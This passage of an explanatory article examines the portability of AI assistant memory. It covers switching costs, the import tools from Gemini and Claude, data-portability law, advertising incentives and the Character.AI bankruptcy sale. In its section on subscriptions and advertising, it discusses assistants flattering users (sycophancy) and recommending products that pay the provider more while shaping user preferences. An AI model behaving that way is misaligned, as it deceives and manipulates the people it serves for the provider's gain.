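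Many users would lose much less by switching. Someone who has given their assistant only a standing instruction that took ten minutes to write could set it up again for $5 worth of time, or about 40 cents a month over a year. But if new models come out so often that the therapist expects to switch again after three months, the $120 works out to $40 a month. The therapist could also keep both assistants and use them for different tasks, although each would then learn only part of what the therapist wants.

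A provider can't always charge existing users a premium for keeping their profile. If it charges everyone the same price, a high price drives away new users, who have no profile to lose. It could instead give newcomers a discount, or keep one price and offer existing users slower models and tighter limits. Providers that expect to profit from loyal users later have a reason to compete for them early, for example with free plans, so users may receive some of the premium's value before they pay it.

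There is little direct evidence of how large these costs are. Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* claims that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep its memory and their chat history, but gives no figures. The companies clearly think the problem is real. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* tells customers of other assistants that they have "spent months teaching another AI" how they work.

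### What moves to a new assistant

Google introduced its import tools on March 26, 2026. According to Sanglaji's *Make the switch* (2026), Gemini's settings page gives the user a prompt to paste into their old assistant. The old assistant replies with a summary of the information it has about them, and the user pastes that into Gemini. Users can also upload a ZIP file of their old chats, then search and continue them in Gemini.

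Google limits imports to five files a day, each up to 5 GB, and says the process can take up to a day (*Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). The import tools are for adults with personal accounts. They were not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom at launch, though PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that British users got them on April 29. Google was still promoting them in November, in *ICYMI* (2026).

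Claude's tool also starts with a prompt for the old assistant. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the prompt requests every stored memory, in the user's own words where possible, including instructions, projects and past corrections. The user pastes the reply into Claude, which turns it into separate memory entries that the user can review. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, so the therapist's handout format would probably transfer, but their love of jazz might not. A user who wants to leave Claude can ask it to write out its memories word for word, then copy the text.

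| What the old assistant uses | Does it move? |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and saved facts | Yes, as text |
| Past chats | Yes, to Gemini, but Claude's tool takes only a summary |
| Email, photos and search history | Only if the user can connect the same services again |
| Records of behavior, such as which suggestions the user accepted | Neither Google nor Anthropic lists them |
| An adapter or user embedding | No, because it works only with the model it belongs to |

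The last row matters little for now, since the main assistants rely on text. If providers began to train adapters for individual users, switching would become harder, because the therapist could take the training data but not the trained adapter.

A summary can also carry errors. Gaertner (2026) points out in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that such a log records both what the user said and what the system inferred they meant. If the old assistant wrongly inferred that the therapist was learning French, the new one receives that inference as a fact, without the conversation that would show how weak the evidence was.

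Importing chats also reduces users' privacy. Google saves the chats in the user's activity record and uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta also accepts chat files, and that users can't easily choose which conversations to bring. The Center for Democracy and Technology built a free tool, Selective Memory, that flags sensitive conversations in a ChatGPT or Claude export so the user can remove them. It runs on the user's device but requires installing the programming language Python, which will put most people off.

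The law does more to help people take data out than to bring it in. Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to receive the personal data they provided to a company in a structured, machine-readable format and to pass it to another company. The right applies when the company processes the data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. European regulators count data the company observed, such as a search history, as provided by the person, but they exclude data the company inferred. The right therefore covers the therapist's chats but probably not a profile a model wrote from them.

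The GDPR's separate right of access, which participants in Dash and colleagues' study used, does cover inferences. California's privacy law, the CCPA, gives residents a right to a portable copy of their data, and its definition of personal information includes inferences a company draws to build a profile. Neither law requires competitors to accept the data or companies to use compatible systems. Google and Anthropic built their import tools to win customers. Companies have much less reason to help customers leave, so the legal right to a copy is most useful for getting data out.

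### Do personal data entrench large providers?

A provider may have an advantage because it has a long history with one person or because it has data on many people. Most of the value of a long history comes early. In the earlier shrinkage example with k = 4, the first 16 observations of a preference remove 80% of the default's error, and the next 984 remove less than 20%. The German news experiment also found little further gain after 50 visits. A rival could quickly learn the preferences that the therapist shows every day, but it might need years to learn the ones that come up only at tax time.

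Learning what many people want improves the assistant's default answers, which benefits even a user who reveals nothing. It also gives the assistant a better prior, or starting estimate, for new users. In the test by Bose and colleagues, knowing what people usually want accounted for about 93% of the improvement over a generic answer. A user who leaves can take their own memories, but the provider keeps whatever their chats have taught it about people in general.

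Suppose a provider estimates the average preference for one kind of task from one observation each of N people. Under the same model as before, the expected error of this default exceeds that of a perfectly known average by (1 + k)/N of the population variance. At k = 4, the excess is 10% of the variance with 50 people and 1% with 500. A small company can therefore learn what people usually want from a routine email about as well as a large one can.

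For rare tasks, the amount of traffic an assistant gets matters much more. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. A task that accounts for one message in a million would come up 2,500 times a day, giving OpenAI 500 examples in about five hours. A rival with a thousandth of the traffic would need 200 days. If only one in 100 of those messages revealed a preference, collecting 500 that did would take OpenAI 20 days and the rival about 55 years.

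In practice, the rival would not have to wait that long, because it could pay annotators, use public datasets, or start from a language model's guess. Arcanjo and colleagues found such a guess to be worth roughly as much as surveying 6 to 40 people. But none of these would give the rival good data on thousands of unusual tasks.

Google has a further advantage because it owns Gmail, Photos and Search. When ChatGPT users connect their Gmail, OpenAI depends on a competitor for access. Personal data therefore seem to protect a provider from competition weakly for common tasks, and more strongly for rare tasks or when the provider owns the services where the data originate. This conclusion rests on a simple model, and the providers have the usage records needed to test it.

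Easier switching can benefit large companies as well as small ones. When people move their chats to Gemini, Google gains training data from its competitors' products.

### Subscriptions and advertising

A provider that charges a flat monthly fee earns more when people renew and less when they use more computing power, so it has no direct reason to prolong a conversation. It gains from learning the therapist's preferences if that makes the therapist more likely to renew.

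But a subscription business can profit from flattery, since people who talked to a sycophantic AI in experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to use it again. The business can also save money by giving locked-in users answers that cost less to produce, as long as the answers don't get bad enough to make them leave.

Advertising changes what the provider earns from each answer. Suppose the therapist asks which treatment table to buy. One table suits them best, but the maker of another pays the provider $20 more per sale. If the assistant recommends the second table and the therapist buys it, the provider earns $20 more and the therapist gets a table worth $40 less to them.

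Suppose the therapist notices and expects this to happen about once a year. In the earlier example, leaving costs $120 without import, so they put up with a $40 loss. Import lowers that cost to $24, so they move. But the therapist sees only the recommendation they received and may never notice the loss, so portability limits this kind of exploitation only if users can tell it is happening.

Advertising can also reward good personalization. If the best table for the therapist also earns the provider the highest commission, or if the provider loses its commission when customers return a product, both the provider and the therapist benefit when the assistant knows the therapist well. Their interests conflict when the most profitable recommendation differs from the best one. A provider paid by advertisers also gains from longer conversations, since each message is another chance to show an ad.

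Over time, the provider could shape preferences as well as exploit them. If the assistant keeps recommending one brand, the therapist may come to prefer it. Later data would then show a real preference for the brand, and the recommendation would pass a test of personal alignment.

In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen expects that the need to pay for computing power will push companies to use personal data in these ways. Bogen adds that even companies without ads want to know their users well, because language models are fairly interchangeable and memory makes people less likely to leave. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who published the essay in her newsletter, recalls in her introduction reading that Facebook identified moments when users felt worthless or vulnerable and sold that information to advertisers.

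The comparison with social media raises serious concerns about incentives, but it applies less well to lock-in. Someone who leaves a social network loses contact with friends who stay, while the therapist can leave an assistant without persuading anyone else to move. But people tell assistants things they would never post, so a provider that wanted to exploit them would have more information to use. Advertisers are already interested, and MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) predicts that imported memories will affect them substantially.

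Companies can also commit not to use what they know about users. ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, a report by an American technology think tank, cites Uber's promise not to base prices on personal characteristics or phone battery level. Under a similar promise, an AI company could not charge more to users who have the most to lose by leaving. But users would need to trust the company, and any later owner, to keep the promise.

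### When the company changes hands

Character.AI, a platform where people chat with AI characters, shows how stored conversations can end up with a new owner. The company behind it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale.

American bankruptcy law calls for an independent privacy ombudsman when a sale of personal data would break the company's own privacy policy. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) recounts that a Justice Department official and 39 states asked the court to appoint one. The company argued that its policy already allowed the transfer. On October 30, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

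In November, a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition agreed to pay $10 million for Character.AI. The company had formed only a day before its bid (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The contract, which Rijo (2026) examined in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, required a court order that would let the chats move to the buyer without users being asked again and would free the buyer from liability for past conversations. Under the contract, Character.AI's privacy assurances expired at closing, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after that.

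Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, put Character.AI's American accounts at more than 21 million, including over 2.1 million registered to minors.

The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the same buyer had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. The sale now excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. The company denies selling data to a data buyer and says it is transferring chats so that users can keep their characters and histories. It describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards. As of December 5, the court had not yet approved the sale, and hearings were due on December 7 and 8.

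The bid works out to about $1.70 per adult American account, a price that also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. Many accounts may be inactive, but the figure suggests how little a buyer might pay for conversations that users consider private. Users do benefit, since they won't have to start over, but people who trusted one company with their conversations could find them with another unless they act first. Even then, *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) points out that users cannot prove that a provider has deleted a memory.

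### What rules would help

ITIF would regulate harmful outcomes, such as fraud, discrimination and manipulation, rather than memory itself. It wants companies to disclose personalization and let users control it, with stricter rules for riskier uses. An assistant that remembers a preferred writing style would face few requirements, while one that influences credit decisions would face more. ITIF warns that constant consent requests make products tiresome to use, and that heavy rules favor large companies, which can afford the lawyers. It cites research that found that, after the GDPR, small European technology companies received less venture capital and large platforms strengthened their position. Most of that evidence predates AI assistants, and much of it concerns advertising.

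Regulating outcomes works only if someone can observe them. The therapist can't see that the assistant passed over a better table, and a regulator would have to compare many private conversations to find a pattern. Bogen notes that outside researchers have struggled to get such data from social media companies. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of several researchers who were studying its personalized ads. It said they had violated users' privacy, which the researchers disputed. The transparency ITIF calls for would help only if companies had to disclose enough for outsiders to check how payments affect recommendations.

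*The Future of Personal AI* (Global Memory Workshop, 2026) proposes a larger change, arguing that people should keep what assistants remember about them in a store they control. The proposal came from a March 2026 workshop at Stanford whose organizers include the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and Amazon's cloud business. An assistant would request only what it needs for a task, users could withdraw access, and a log would record who had read what. The store would also separate what users said from what a model inferred. The organizers expect that if providers keep control of memory, switching costs will rise, and schools and clinics will end up renting information about the people they serve.

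The therapist could then change assistants without exporting anything. But someone has to run the store, keep it secure and make it easy to use, and earlier personal data stores never became widely used. The system could also produce the stream of permission requests that ITIF worries about, unless users can set broad rules once.

ITIF and the workshop's participants both favor portability, but ITIF wants governments to encourage it, while the participants want open standards first because established companies have little incentive to agree on them. The Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that works on moving data between services, has drafted a common format for conversation histories, described in *AI & Data Portability*. In *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), the nonprofit welcomes recent progress but worries that companies will go back to using people's data to keep them from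 switching services.

The workshop's organizers also suggest giving conversations with AI something close to attorney–client privilege, though they note that they did not design the report as policy guidance. Such protection might limit who could demand to see the chats but wouldn't necessarily stop a bankrupt company from selling them. With a store like the one the organizers propose, Character.AI's users could have cut off the new owner's access to everything except what the company had already copied.
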